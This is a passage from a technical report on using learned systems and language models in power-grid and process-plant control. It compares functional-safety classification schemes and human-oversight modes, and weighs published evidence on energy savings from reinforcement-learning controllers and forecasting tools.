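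Reserving some work for operators keeps them in practice but gives up any advantage the software has on that work. Suppose a grid has 30 overloads a year that require switching, and five dispatchers share the desk. Each dispatcher handles about six a year without automation and none if the software takes them all. If the utility reserves every third overload for manual work, each dispatcher gets two a year, and the grid loses any benefit of the software in ten cases. The manual cases also tend to be easy ones, because operators don't want to practise during an emergency.

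Simulator training avoids that risk but takes working time. Staffing one desk all year takes 8,760 hours, or about five people at 1,750 hours each. Four eight-hour days of takeover practice per person add up to 160 hours, a little under 2% of the desk's hours. Instructors and a simulator that can reproduce the software's failures add to the cost. A large grid operator can afford this, but it is harder for a small waterworks with three operators and no simulator.

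Staffing may be the larger cost. Kovesdi and colleagues explain that American nuclear plants want digital automation largely to reduce operating and maintenance costs. But a company that relies on operators as a fallback has to keep enough trained people on shift to take over at the worst moment, so it can't count their salaries as savings. If it does cut the crew, it should rerun the takeover test with the smaller crew.

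## Rules that sort functions by the harm a failure can do

An operator who can take over in time limits the harm from a failed learned system, but designers also need to judge each function's criticality, which is how much harm can follow if it fails or acts wrongly. Standards bodies, equipment suppliers, security agencies and academics have published rules that sort functions by criticality, or by something close to it, and state what a learned system may do in each group. Five of these schemes are relevant to grids and process plants. None is a law, although safety assessors rely on some of them.

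None of the five supports letting a language model decide when to shut a plant down. They differ on whether another kind of learned system may make that decision, and on whether software may switch transmission lines without a dispatcher's approval.

### How close the learned system is to a safety function

In January 2024 ISO/IEC published TR 5469, its technical report on AI and functional safety. As a technical report, it sets no requirements, and its classification is only an example. One input to the classification is the usage level, which describes how close the AI is to a safety function.

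| Usage level | Position of the AI | Example in a process plant |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Inside a safety-related system, where it can make decisions automatically | A network that decides when to trip the column |
| A2 | Inside a safety-related system, without automatic decisions | Diagnostics that report a sticking valve |
| B1 | Used only to develop a safety-related system that decides automatically | A tool that works out trip settings for an ordinary logic solver |
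| B2 | Used only in development, without automatic decisions | A tool that suggests test cases to engineers |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A temperature controller whose errors can raise the pressure |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | Energy reports produced on a separate network |

The other input is the technology class, which depends on whether developers have a way to show that the technology is dependable. They can build and review class I technology under existing functional-safety standards. For class II, those standards are not enough, but developers can identify further methods that meet the remaining requirements. For class III, nobody knows adequate methods.

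One product can contain components from several classes. The software libraries that run a neural network are ordinary code and belong in class I, while ISO/IEC expects the network itself to fall in class II or III. A simple linear model can be in class I if engineers set its coefficients by hand or can check them after training.

At levels A1 to C, developers can follow existing standards for class I, need additional requirements for class II, and have no accepted route for class III. At level D, existing standards are enough for every class because the AI cannot affect the safety function. Level D is also the only level at which a model may keep learning while in use.

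For a class II system, developers choose the properties that data collection, training and the production of outputs should each have. They then choose methods for achieving those properties and criteria for accepting the result. If a neural network performed the overpressure shutdown (d), its test data should cover every cause of overpressure in the plant's hazard analysis, and small sensor errors should not change its decision. The developers would then have to argue that meeting all the criteria makes the remaining risk acceptable.

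Column temperature control (b) belongs at level C. ISO/IEC's example of that level is an AI technique that raises or lowers the number of demands on a safety system. In the earlier valve example, one demand in ten years led to an overpressure about once in 2,300 years. If a learned temperature controller pushed the pressure to its limit once a year, an overpressure would occur about once in 230 years, even with the same safety system.

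André Steimers and Thomas Bömer object that the scheme in the 2022 draft ignores the actual risk from the whole system and its application. KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety in standardisation, published their critique, *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*. Suppose similar neural networks run the overpressure shutdowns on an air tank in an empty shed and a chlorine tank beside a town. Both networks are at level A1 and in the same class, so they get the same verdict.

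A footnote to the published ISO/IEC table partly addresses this by basing the extra requirements for class II on the risk-reduction concepts of existing standards. Under those standards, engineers analyse the hazard and assign a SIL, so the chlorine tank would need stronger evidence than the air tank. Severity therefore counts, but only at this later step, and the table sets no level of risk above which a learned system is unacceptable.

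Steimers and Bömer also object that the classes depend on compliance with standards rather than on features of the technology. A newly published verification method could move an unchanged network from class III to class II. That is reasonable if the class is meant to reflect the available evidence. But classes defined this way give assessors little help with a new design, and two assessors could class the same network differently. Steimers and Bömer would rather sort technologies by the risk factors that ISO/IEC discusses later in the report, such as how transparent the model is and how complex its surroundings are. In the published version, ISO/IEC calls these factors highly relevant to the classification but gives no rule for weighing them.

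### The "not recommended" entry for AI

IEC 61508 is the general standard for safety functions. The 2010 edition of its software part, IEC 61508-3, grades AI "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above and is neutral at SIL 1, according to *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, an Analog Devices blog post from early 2018. A developer may still use a "not recommended" technique after justifying it during safety planning and getting the assessor's agreement. Even so, engineers sometimes describe the standard as a ban on AI. For example, *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability* (2022) presents the EU's proposed law as opening up an industry where AI "was previously forbidden".

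The entry's full name, "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", is narrower than either account. It appears in a table of software architecture techniques, next to graceful degradation (keeping up a reduced service after a fault) and dynamic reconfiguration. Another part of the standard describes the technique favourably. Analog Devices quotes its statement that AI-based systems may support supervisory actions "in a very efficient way". Read literally, the entry covers AI that helps a safety system deal with faults, and the standard has no entry for a neural network that itself decides when to trip. KAN's critics came close to this reading when they wrote that IEC 61508 contains no usable information on AI.

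The literal reading gives developers less freedom than it appears to, because the rest of the standard still applies. ISO/IEC checked each row of the tables in IEC 61508-3 to see which techniques suit AI. Many do, including functional testing and version control. But coding standards are very difficult to apply to a trained model, and formal proof is hardly possible for a whole AI application. Tests that aim to run every line of a program also reveal less than usual, because a simple network performs the same multiplications and additions for every input. One test can therefore run all of its code and show almost nothing about its decisions. A developer of a SIL 2 shutdown network would struggle with these ordinary requirements even if the IEC deleted the entry on AI.

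The 2010 edition is close to being replaced. The final draft of the new software part reached the formal approval stage on 1 June 2026, according to IEC. Voting on Part 1, the general requirements, closes on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026). The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* puts publication in early 2027.

The new edition borrows the technology classes from TR 5469. In the 2025 draft that BSI, the British standards body, put out for comment, Part 1 applies to class I software, and to class II software if developers also meet the requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440. The draft lets engineers assign a SIL to the hardware that runs software of any class. A vendor could therefore truthfully sell a SIL 3 computer running a class III network even if nobody had shown that the network's decisions were reliable enough for SIL 3. The draft does not settle whether the "fault correction" entry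 will remain, and ISO/IEC describes that entry as under review.

TS 22440 is the successor to TR 5469 and, as a technical specification, can set requirements. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* explains that AI and functional-safety specialists are writing it together. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against an AI system, and AI as a development tool. Its requirements, guidance and examples are in separate parts. ISO/IEC closed the committee-stage vote on the examples in April 2026, and the requirements part is also still in development. If the new IEC 61508 comes out first, it will provide for class II systems, but their developers will lack the final requirements it depends on.

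### Grades of consequence and the suppliers' bright line

Few functions in a grid control centre carry a SIL, so a scheme built around safety functions gives little guidance on most of the centre's work. A working group of suppliers, including ABB, Honeywell, Rockwell Automation and Schneider Electric, started instead with the system the AI would control. Its briefing, *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), supports research by Tim Roxey, a former chief security officer of NERC. The International Society of Automation (ISA) hosted the group, but the briefing is not an official ISA position.

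The group grades the controlled system by the consequences of a failure. It then treats generative AI, which in a control room mostly means language models, differently from other machine learning.

| Criticality | Examples | Generative AI | Other machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | Safety-related nuclear systems; grid systems whose failure could cause a cascading outage | Guides the operator, who decides | May act alone |
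| Middle | Nuclear systems "important to safety"; medium-impact grid systems | Informs the operator, who decides | May act alone |
| Lowest | The rest of a nuclear plant; low-impact grid systems | May take limited actions alone | May act alone |

The operator who makes the decision is the "command broker". The group draws a "bright line" between the highest and middle grades and allows no generative system to act autonomously in the highest. But the operator also decides in the middle grade, so the limit on generative AI actually falls between the middle and lowest grades.

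The group's verdict on other machine learning does not change. It accepts closed-loop use in the highest grade, for example in advanced safety instrumented systems, because such models can be deterministic. A deterministic model gives the same output for the same input, which makes it testable. The group still wants developers to red-team applications in the top two grades, which means having testers attack the system to find weaknesses.

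The briefing is not fully consistent on this point. In a passage for regulators, the group advises restricting AI in safety-related nuclear systems and in the functions that balance and coordinate the grid, without distinguishing generative AI from other kinds. A regulator who followed that passage would be much stricter than one who followed the table.

### Human approval and the option of doing without AI

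The guidance that CISA and ASD's ACSC issued in December 2025 with seven other agencies from North America, Europe and New Zealand does not grade functions by criticality. The agencies advise owners to consider first whether an established technology already meets the need. For the demand forecast (a), a grid operator would compare a learned model with its existing statistical one and weigh any gain in accuracy against the extra computers, security and maintenance. In the agencies' fictional example, a company that wants to predict generator failures writes down its targets in advance, including 30 days' warning, 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs.

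If AI still looks like the best choice, the agencies advise owners to limit its active control of equipment without a human in the loop, both for safety and because the AI may respond too slowly for the process. Owners should also be able to return to conventional automation or manual operation, and should decide beforehand what threshold triggers the switch. For column temperature (b), the rule might be that the old feedback loop takes over if the temperature stays more than 2 °C from its target for five minutes.

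The agencies use their strongest wording for language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" because the models can produce plausible but false information. The guidance is more permissive about other learned systems. For example, it lists small pre-trained models that help maintain a known safe state as a possible use at Purdue Level 1. All of the advice is voluntary, and the word "limit" lets owners decide how much closed-loop use is acceptable.

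Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, are more specific about when a person should approve an action. They consider how complex the task is, how serious an error would be and how much time there is. From these they derive four modes of oversight:

- Fully automated operation suits tasks for which people are too slow, such as balancing load within milliseconds or stopping a cascading electrical failure, provided that the design assures functional safety.
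- With a human on the loop, the AI acts while a person watches and can override it. This suits steady operation and predictive maintenance.
- With a human in the loop, the AI cannot proceed until a person approves. This suits decisions with serious consequences, such as restoring service or reconfiguring a network.
- With a human in command, people set the goals and limits within which the AI works. This suits crises and large-scale failures.

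Human-in-the-loop operation counts as advisory use, while the fully automated and human-on-the-loop modes count as closed-loop use. One installation may switch between modes or use several at once.

Sharma and Pursiainen want people involved because AI can handle uncertainty that resembles its training data but may behave unpredictably in a failure unlike earlier ones. They concede that people make worse decisions under stress and information overload. Their paper is conceptual and mainly about robots. They assigned the modes by reasoned judgement and did not test whether the modes lead to better outcomes.

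### The four functions under all five schemes

The schemes do not name these exact functions, so some of the entries below are interpretations. The suppliers, for example, grade functions only in nuclear plants and grids. By analogy, the shutdown (d) belongs in their highest grade and column temperature (b) in the middle one. Line switching (c) belongs in the highest grade if a mistake could cause a cascading outage.

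| Function | TR 5469 | IEC 61508-3 (2010) | Suppliers' bright line | Joint agency guidance | Oversight modes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Next-day demand forecast | Level D, or C if errors could add demands on a safety function | No entry applies | Machine learning may act alone; the rule for language models depends on the grade | Acceptable if established methods fall short | Automated, with a person supervising |
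| (b) Column temperature control | Level C: extra requirements for class II, no route for class III | No entry applies | Machine learning may act alone; language models may only advise | Limit closed-loop use; keep a conventional fallback | Automated, with a person supervising |
| (c) Relieving an overloaded line | Level C, as for (b) | No entry applies | Machine learning may act alone; language models may only advise | Limit closed-loop use; keep a fallback | A person approves, unless there is too little time |
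| (d) Shutdown on overpressure | Level A1: extra requirements for class II, no route for class III | Neutral at SIL 1 and "not recommended" above it, if the entry covers trip decisions | Machine learning may act alone; language models may only advise | No language models; otherwise as for (b) | Fully automated, if the design assures functional safety |

The forecast (a) causes the least disagreement, but it is much more critical when it is connected to equipment than when planners review it the day before. *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* describes a fictional case in which an operator, through an AI assistant, relies on an incorrect learned day-ahead forecast to set how much power a vehicle-charging station may draw. The station draws too much, and the local line that supplies it overloads and disconnects. The suppliers put this event in their highest grade because the assistant could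 also have run in closed loop.

For column temperature (b), the schemes differ mostly in emphasis. The agencies' preference for established technology matters most in practice, because a conventional control loop already exists and usually works. The other rules become relevant only if a company expects a real improvement in energy use or purity.

Severity and speed conflict in line switching (c). The suppliers would let a deterministic policy act alone even in the highest grade, whereas Sharma and Pursiainen want a person to approve any reconfiguration. In the takeover example, approval took 9 minutes, which is too long for a line loaded to 140% of its rating or more. At 130%, the same heating formula gives 12 minutes before the line sags dangerously, so there is time for approval.

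Sharma and Pursiainen put stopping cascading failures in a fully automated category, which would also fit those severe overloads. Which of their modes applies to (c) therefore depends on the time available. A utility could require approval up to 130% and allow automatic action above that, but this split has the same drawback as the adaptive schemes described earlier, because the learned policy acts alone in the rarest conditions. Having conventional equipment carry out pre-approved switching plans would satisfy more of the rules.

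The schemes differ most on the overpressure shutdown (d). The suppliers accept closed-loop machine learning there because it is deterministic. Under ISO/IEC, acceptance depends on whether developers have adequate methods to show that the model is dependable, and the final requirements for class II do not exist yet. Sharma and Pursiainen make full automation conditional on functional safety, which leaves the decision to the standards. These differences matter little for a simple pressure limit, which a relay or an ordinary logic solver can enforce, but they matter more for a hazard that no single threshold can detect, such as a runaway reaction visible only in a pattern across several sensors.

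### Whether determinism marks the right boundary

The suppliers' argument grew out of experience in nuclear plants. In the 1990s, circuit boards there measured temperatures, pressures and flows, and could shut down a reactor without an operator. Engineers could test the boards' logic rigorously. The digital controllers that replaced them often ran more than 20,000 lines of code, which some engineers consider the limit for formal methods, which prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. Plant owners won approval for these upgrades by offering performance testing instead of proof. The suppliers see machine learning as a continuation of this practice. They argue that its algorithms can be deterministic and that semi-formal methods can mostly verify them, while generative AI is too complex and variable for either.

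A neural network whose parameters no longer change is deterministic, but a test proves only what it does for the input tested. Suppose a shutdown network reads ten sensors, each with 100 distinguishable values. That makes 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, combinations, and a computer testing a million a second would need about three million years to test them all. An untested combination may lie between two tested ones and still lead to a different decision. ISO/IEC describes how tiny, carefully chosen changes to an input can vastly change a model's output, and warns that noise or hardware faults may also shift it.

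Engineers don't test a pressure relay at every possible pressure either. They know it is meant to trip above a set limit, so a few tests around that limit represent the whole range. ISO/IEC makes a similar point about conventional software. The program's structure partly matches the problem's, which helps testers choose cases efficiently, and most trained models lack this match. The relay is easy to verify because its rule is simple and known, so repeatability alone would not make a network as easy to verify.

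IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) explains that traditional safety arguments require developers to prove both that a system operates deterministically and that this operation is safe across all its functionality. The charging-station case shows why determinism alone is not enough. The forecast came from a support vector machine, which gives the same output for the same input once trained, but the forecast was still wrong. As a remedy, the suppliers propose checking the model's results against live grid data.

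The suppliers also write that machine learning can keep adjusting itself as it runs. If it does, the plant is no longer using exactly the model that engineers tested, and an old test result may not hold even for the same input. This is a good reason for ISO/IEC's rule that training must end before use at every level except D.

Language models do not have to be random, either. At each step, the model calculates a probability for every possible next fragment of text, and the software usually draws one at random. Engineers can make it always take the most probable fragment. If they also make the hardware perform its arithmetic in the same order each time, the model becomes deterministic, so the same alarm text always produces the same reply. Its reply to an unfamiliar alarm may still be false, yet a strict reading of the bright line would permit it to run a reactor's safety systems, which the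 suppliers clearly do not intend.

Their definition of non-determinism is slightly broader, since it includes different outputs from similar inputs. This sensitivity to small changes is also a weakness of many frozen neural networks. But some random behaviour is easy to verify. Solar inverters, for instance, can wait a random time before reconnecting after an outage, so that they do not all return at once. An engineer can still state the shortest and longest possible wait and check that both are safe.

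The suppliers are still right to want repeatability. If a deterministic model fails a test, engineers can reproduce the failure, look for its cause and confirm that a correction works. After an accident, investigators can replay the recorded inputs and get the same decision. With a random model, one successful run does not show that the next will succeed, so testers have to repeat every case many times.

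The bright line also roughly matches a difference in how much engineers can check. For example, a small model might read three temperatures and return a valve position between 0 and 100%. Taking 100 values for each temperature gives a million combinations, which the same computer could test in a second. If engineers also know how steeply the output can change, they can calculate how far it could vary between the tested points. A language-model agent accepts almost any text and can write any command that the surrounding software will carry out, so nobody can test it this way.

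Many learned systems fall between these extremes. A switching policy for (c) may read thousands of measurements, and engineers can test only a tiny fraction of the grid states it could encounter. Because the policy is deterministic, the suppliers' table would let it open breakers on its own in the highest grade. A better condition would require developers to show that the policy's action stays within safe limits for every input in a stated operating range.

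If they cannot show this for the model alone, they may be able to show it for the model together with a conventional guard, a non-learned component that limits or overrides the model's output. Suppliers have a precedent for this. For certain digital systems whose failure could have extremely severe consequences, engineers accepted that they could not fully verify the complex controller, so they surrounded it with a simple logic device that they could test completely.

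## What learned systems gain over conventional control

Testing a learned controller and surrounding it with simpler equipment costs money, so utilities and plant owners need to know what they get in return. Some published savings are large, such as 40% less steam on a distillation column or 40% less energy for cooling data centres. How much of a saving comes from learning depends mostly on what the learned controller replaced.

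### What a fair comparison needs

Suppose a column uses 100 tonnes of steam a day under a controller that nobody has adjusted for ten years. An engineer could cut this to 92 tonnes by retuning the controller, and a learned controller would cut it to 88. The learned controller's supplier can truthfully advertise a 12% saving, but learning accounts for only 4 of the 12 tonnes saved, or 4.3% of what the column would use with the retuned controller.

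The two controllers must also perform the same function. If the old one holds each valve at a fixed target and the new one coordinates the whole unit, the comparison mixes the benefits of learning and coordination. Model predictive control also coordinates the whole unit, so it is the natural baseline in a process plant. The survey *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (2024) attributes the popularity of such methods to how well they already meet many of the requirements for an ideal controller, such as respecting constraints.

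A trial has to last long enough to include different seasons and some upsets, such as a failed sensor or a change in the feed. It should also count interventions, fallbacks and shutdowns, because a few very bad days can go unnoticed in an average saving. For example, if a controller saves 5% of a plant's energy but causes one extra shutdown a year that wastes two weeks' worth of energy, the net saving is about 1%.

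### Reinforcement learning on a distillation column

The longest-running published case in a chemical plant is close to function (b). In January and February 2022, the control-system maker Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR let a reinforcement-learning controller run part of a distillation column in Japan for 35 days (Yokogawa, 2022). The column separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. The controller had to keep the liquid in the column at the right level while using as much waste heat as possible in place of steam. It operated in closed loop, setting the valve positions itself.

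The project took 18 months. Yokogawa built a simulator from the column's design information and trained the controller on it, then checked the controller's outputs against past operating data, including periods when something had gone wrong. In the advisory stage that followed, operators typed the suggested valve positions into the control system by hand. The companies connected the controller to the valves only after this stage, and they left the plant's existing safety functions in place.

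During the 35 days, the product met its specifications, and Yokogawa says that operators basically only had to monitor. The 40% steam saving was reported a year later, after the controller had run through outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40 °C. Yokogawa (2023) measures the saving against manual control, and a footnote says it covers only the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level. As a share of all the steam the column uses, the saving could be much smaller.

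Manual control was a realistic baseline here because earlier attempts to automate the two valves had failed. In Yokogawa's undated account of the project, *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff say they had tried the ordinary control system and advanced process control, which uses a mathematical model to adjust the targets of feedback loops. Yokogawa doesn't say how good those attempts were, so the case can't show that learning beats a well-designed predictive controller. Some of the saving probably comes from automation of any kind, because a conventional controller with two outputs can operate both valves at the same time, which one employee remarked a person cannot do.

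In the same account, operators telephoned several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. The controller now keeps the level within 5% of its target, and the goal is 2%. Yokogawa is less clear about whether the same controller ran throughout. In 2023 it cited as a strength that the same model could stay in use after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown. In the later account, a new and more stable version took over in April 2022, after a shutdown. The first 35 days and the year that followed may therefore have tested two different versions.

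A second closed-loop deployment is at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several coordinated controllers of the same type run the unit that removes acid gases from natural gas. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) gives initial results of 10 to 15% less steam and amine (the solvent that absorbs the gases) and about 5% less electricity. The article doesn't state the baseline or how long the measurements lasted, and the detailed evaluation was still under way. Fadhili is therefore better evidence that closed-loop learned control can work at a second site than of how much it saves.

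### Cooling buildings and data centres

The fairest published comparison of learned and conventional control comes from cooling. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru et al., 2022) reports trials that DeepMind, Google and the equipment company Trane ran at a university and at a commercial building with shops, flats and a clinic. For three months at each site, the learned controller and Trane's rule-based controller controlled the cooling on alternate days. The researchers discarded the first two hours after each change and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The learned controller used 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the commercial building.

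Every five minutes, the software generated about 100,000 permitted combinations of targets and on/off commands. A group of neural networks predicted the energy use of each combination and its effect on measurements such as temperatures and flows. The software then usually chose the action a that minimised

μ_E(a) + α·σ_E(a), subject to μ_c(a) + α·σ_c(a) ≤ u

where μ_E is the average energy prediction, μ_c is the average prediction for a measurement with limit u, each σ is the disagreement between the networks, and α sets how cautious the software is. Occasionally it tried an action it was less sure about, to learn from the result. The networks retrained every day on the new data.

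Trane's rules were a stronger baseline than most buildings have, because engineers had tuned them while preparing the sites. But they were still fixed rules, and the trials did not include a predictive controller. The learned controller saved energy partly by making the water that cools the chillers colder than the rules did. This used more power in the cooling towers but saved more in the chillers. An optimiser with a good physical model could find the same trade-off. Luo and colleagues preferred reinforcement learning because nobody has to build and maintain such a model for every building. They still had to specify 59 limits on actions and 24 on measurements, and spent considerable time with Trane getting them right.

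Three months in a mild part of the year do not establish an annual saving. The learned controller did best in cool weather and at low load. Its advantage shrank on hot, busy days, when the equipment runs near full capacity and leaves the controller few choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reasonably describes the trials as two live experiments, not as a broad, lasting rollout.

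Reported savings are larger in data centres. In 2016, Google reported a 40% cut in cooling energy from a neural network used in an advisory role. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) recounts later criticism that the claim lacked peer review and that others could not reproduce it. The same paper cites a 2025 deployment in a working data centre that saved 14 to 21% with offline reinforcement learning, which trains on recorded data. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), early work with deep reinforcement learning reported cooling cost reductions of a little over 10%, but only in comparison with manually configured settings. That review also finds that evidence from deployment has not kept up with the development of algorithms.

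Much of the newer work is still in simulation. *LC-Opt* (2025) simulates liquid cooling for supercomputers so that researchers can compare controllers. Its developers plan to run a controller in shadow mode before it acts on real equipment. In shadow mode, the software receives live measurements and records what it would do, while the existing system stays in charge. This can reveal bad decisions before they affect the plant, but it can't measure savings directly, because the plant never carries out the learned controller's choices.

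### How much would remain against predictive control

No learned controller could outperform a predictive controller that had an exact model of the plant, had unlimited computing time and looked far enough ahead. Learning can therefore help where the model is poor or the calculation is too slow. *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes* (2024) explains that predictive control depends heavily on the accuracy of its model, but that a learned controller also depends on the fidelity of its simulator. If engineers use the same equations for the model and the simulator, as they could have done with the Yokkaichi column's design information, the learned controller starts with no better knowledge of the plant than the predictive one.

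*Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Control of a District Cooling Energy Plant* (2022) reports that a learned controller cut energy costs by 8% against a baseline controller in simulation. Other researchers had reported similar savings from predictive control, so the learned controller's clearest advantage over predictive control was that it needed only a fraction of the computation while running. This comparison is weaker evidence than a test of both controllers on one plant, because the savings come from different studies.

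| Case | Status and use | Baseline | Reported gain | What would probably remain against good predictive control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yokkaichi distillation column | Routine operation, closed-loop | Manual control | 40% less steam for holding the level | Unknown; earlier model-based attempts failed, but their quality is unclear |
| Fadhili gas plant | In operation and under evaluation, closed-loop | Not stated | 10–15% less amine and steam, about 5% less power | Unknown |
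| University and commercial building | Three-month trials, closed-loop | Tuned rules | 9% and 13% less energy | Less than the reported gain; also less modelling work |
| District cooling plant | Simulation, closed-loop | Baseline controller | 8% lower energy cost | Little or no energy saving; faster calculation |

The last column is a judgement, since none of these cases tested both controllers on the same equipment. Operators of a plant that already has a good predictive controller should expect much smaller gains than those reported. A plant that still relies on manual control or old rules may get most of the reported gain, but conventional control might also provide much of it.

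### Forecasts and faster power-flow calculations

The baseline for the learned demand forecast (a) is the grid operator's existing statistical model, since a predictive controller would use a forecast, not replace it. The learned and statistical models should forecast the same days from the weather forecasts available at the time, because a model given the actual weather would have an unfair advantage.

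Suppose a grid operator expects 50,000 MW of demand and a learned model reduces the average forecast error from 3% to 2.5%, or by 250 MW. But if the new model misses demand on the coldest evening of the year by 10% and the old one would have missed it by 6%, the new model's error is 2,000 MW larger when the grid has the least spare capacity. A comparison of the two models therefore has to include their largest errors as well as the average, and how their forecasts affect the operator's decisions. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* finds that researchers in that field rarely connect a model's accuracy to the energy it saves, and a grid operator could easily make the same mistake.

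ERCOT uses learned models to forecast how much energy the Texas grid's batteries hold and how much power will be demanded by large flexible users, which can cut their consumption quickly. Both quantities have become important to the grid. The tools forecast two hours, a day and a week ahead, and update every hour. They average the results of seven models, and a separate neural network provides an additional forecast for some extreme weather. Most of the seven models combine decision trees, which have difficulty predicting values beyond the range of their training data, so a separate model makes sense for those days. ERCOT uses the forecasts routinely, in an advisory role. It argues that traditional methods often fail to capture fast-changing demand, which is plausible, but measuring the improvement requires a comparison like the one above.

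Grid operators also have to calculate optimal power flow, the cheapest combination of power station outputs that meets demand and keeps every line within its rating. The security-constrained version must also keep the grid within limits after the loss of a line or power station. The time this calculation takes limits the scope of ERCOT's real-time studies, and ERCOT lists machine learning as a possible way to speed it up. Developers usually solve many cases with a conventional optimiser and train a neural network to predict the solutions.

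A network trained this way learns to imitate the optimiser's answers, so its main gain is speed. Suppose the optimiser takes 60 seconds per case and the network takes a tenth of a second. In five minutes the optimiser can study 5 cases and the network 3,000. The network's answers may load a line slightly above its rating, because training to reduce average error does not guarantee that every limit holds. It would be sensible to use the network in an advisory role to screen the 3,000 cases, and the optimiser to solve the few that look worst. This remains a potential use at ERCOT. A fair test would compare it with a conventional optimiser that starts from the previous solution, which is often much faster than starting from scratch.

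### Switching and grid studies in simulation

RTE, the French transmission operator, launched a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) in 2019. They test something close to function (c). Software runs a simulated grid in closed loop, usually in five-minute steps, and can change how lines connect at substations or adjust generation. Lines that stay overloaded for several steps disconnect, and the run ends if the grid collapses. The score depends on how long the software keeps the grid running and at what cost.

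The competitions have shown that switching can keep a simulated grid running where doing nothing would let it fail. That is a weak comparison, since a dispatcher would act. Strong entries have often used a learned policy to shortlist actions and the simulator to test them before choosing one, so it is hard to tell how much of their success comes from learning and how much from conventional search. A better test would give a search program without a learned shortlist the same simulator and the same few minutes. The learned policy's likely advantage is finding promising combinations sooner, which is useful when a line has only 5 or 8 minutes left.

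RTE is also testing language-model agents for grid studies. Picault and Goubet (2026), in *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers*, connected an agent to RTE's power-system simulator through 34 software tools. An engineer might ask for an N-1 analysis, which checks whether the grid stays within its limits after losing any single component. The planning agent proposes steps, the engineer approves them, and another agent loads the network, sets up the outages, runs the simulator and summarises the violations. It can also export the study as an ordinary program for others to check. The simulator calculates the power flows, so any mistakes by the agent would be setting up the wrong study or misreporting the result.

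In preliminary tests, the agent completed such an analysis on standard test networks and on real-size French grids. These tests covered advisory use on simulated cases, and Picault and Goubet leave quantitative benchmarking to future work. For a study that RTE repeats every week, an engineer's conventional script would be enough and would give the same answer each time. An agent could save more time on new questions or on studies with many variants, such as RTE's ten-year development plan, which combines 18 sets of assumptions about production and consumption.

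Success on test cases may not carry over to a control room. In *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) surveyed agents in power systems and three other fields. They found mismatches between benchmark tests and operational requirements, and failures specific to each field that general agent tests do not detect.

### Why the gains are largest where failures are mild

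Column control and cooling suit learning because the controller gets frequent feedback on its choices, and a bad choice usually wastes only some energy or product. At one decision every five minutes, a cooling plant produces 288 examples a day. If the overpressure shutdown (d) has to act once in ten years, it would take 2,880 years to produce as many. Frequent feedback also makes a gain of a few per cent measurable within months.

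Mild failures matter because a learned controller needs data on the results of different actions. Luo and colleagues had months of records from the rule-based controller, but it had made many of the same choices throughout. Networks trained on those records often predicted energy use from the weather and load alone, regardless of the controller's actions. Letting the software try different settings produced better data. A poor setting in a cooling plant may waste electricity or make a building a little warm, but an experimental switching action on a live grid could black out a town. Developers therefore have to do most of the exploring for (c) in a simulator, and all of it for (d).

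In the same trials, the researchers excluded the decision about what order to start the chillers in, because feedback on it was infrequent. The order can change only every few weeks, and judging a choice would have required predictions weeks ahead.

Published results are also skewed because companies choose functions where mistakes do little harm for their first trials, and are more likely to announce trials that go well. A saving on a cooling plant is therefore poor evidence about a shutdown system, and the absence of large published gains in dangerous functions doesn't prove that learning would fail there.

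### Why lower costs do not establish greater safety

Most of the measured gains are in energy or materials. Yokogawa also lists improved safety as a benefit at the chemical plant, because operators have less to do and make fewer mistakes. That is plausible, but the company gives no figures for accidents or near misses, and operators who do less manual work also get less practice for when the controller fails. In the cooling trials, the learned controller saved energy without making the building less comfortable, but it kept measurements within their limits about as often as the rules did, which is not a gain in safety.

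Steadier column control could still improve safety by reducing how often the overpressure shutdown has to act. But if dangerous pressure rises happen only about once in ten years, a trial of a few months could not detect the difference.

Better forecasts can either improve safety or lower costs, depending on how people use them. With a more accurate demand forecast, a grid operator can keep the same reserves and run short less often, or reduce the reserves and save money at the same risk. The operator can't get both benefits in full, so claiming both would count the same improvement twice.

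### Adoption in late 2026

ERCOT's August 2025 white paper shows how limited the use of learned systems still was at a large grid operator. Besides the two forecasting tools, ERCOT was developing a tool to find errors in the data behind its real-time electricity prices. Its existing rule-based check is slow, and some errors could go unnoticed for more than six months. Early results suggested that the new tool finds the causes of errors faster. The other uses in the paper, including advising operators during emergencies, were only possibilities, and ERCOT called its assessment of them preliminary.

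ERCOT attributes slow adoption partly to the difficulty of explaining what learned models do. Much of its data is also incomplete or spread over separate systems, it has mostly hired for experience with power systems, and security standards restrict its use of cloud computing. RTE's work with language-model agents was still in preliminary tests in July 2026.

Process plants have gone further with closed-loop use. The controller on the Yokkaichi column is now a routine part of operations, and Fadhili has followed. Yokogawa announced in *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) that AI functions would become standard in CENTUM, its main plant control system, from 19 November 2026. This makes learned control easier to try at plants that use CENTUM, but it is not yet known how many will connect it to their valves.

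## What it costs to show that a learned system is reliable enough

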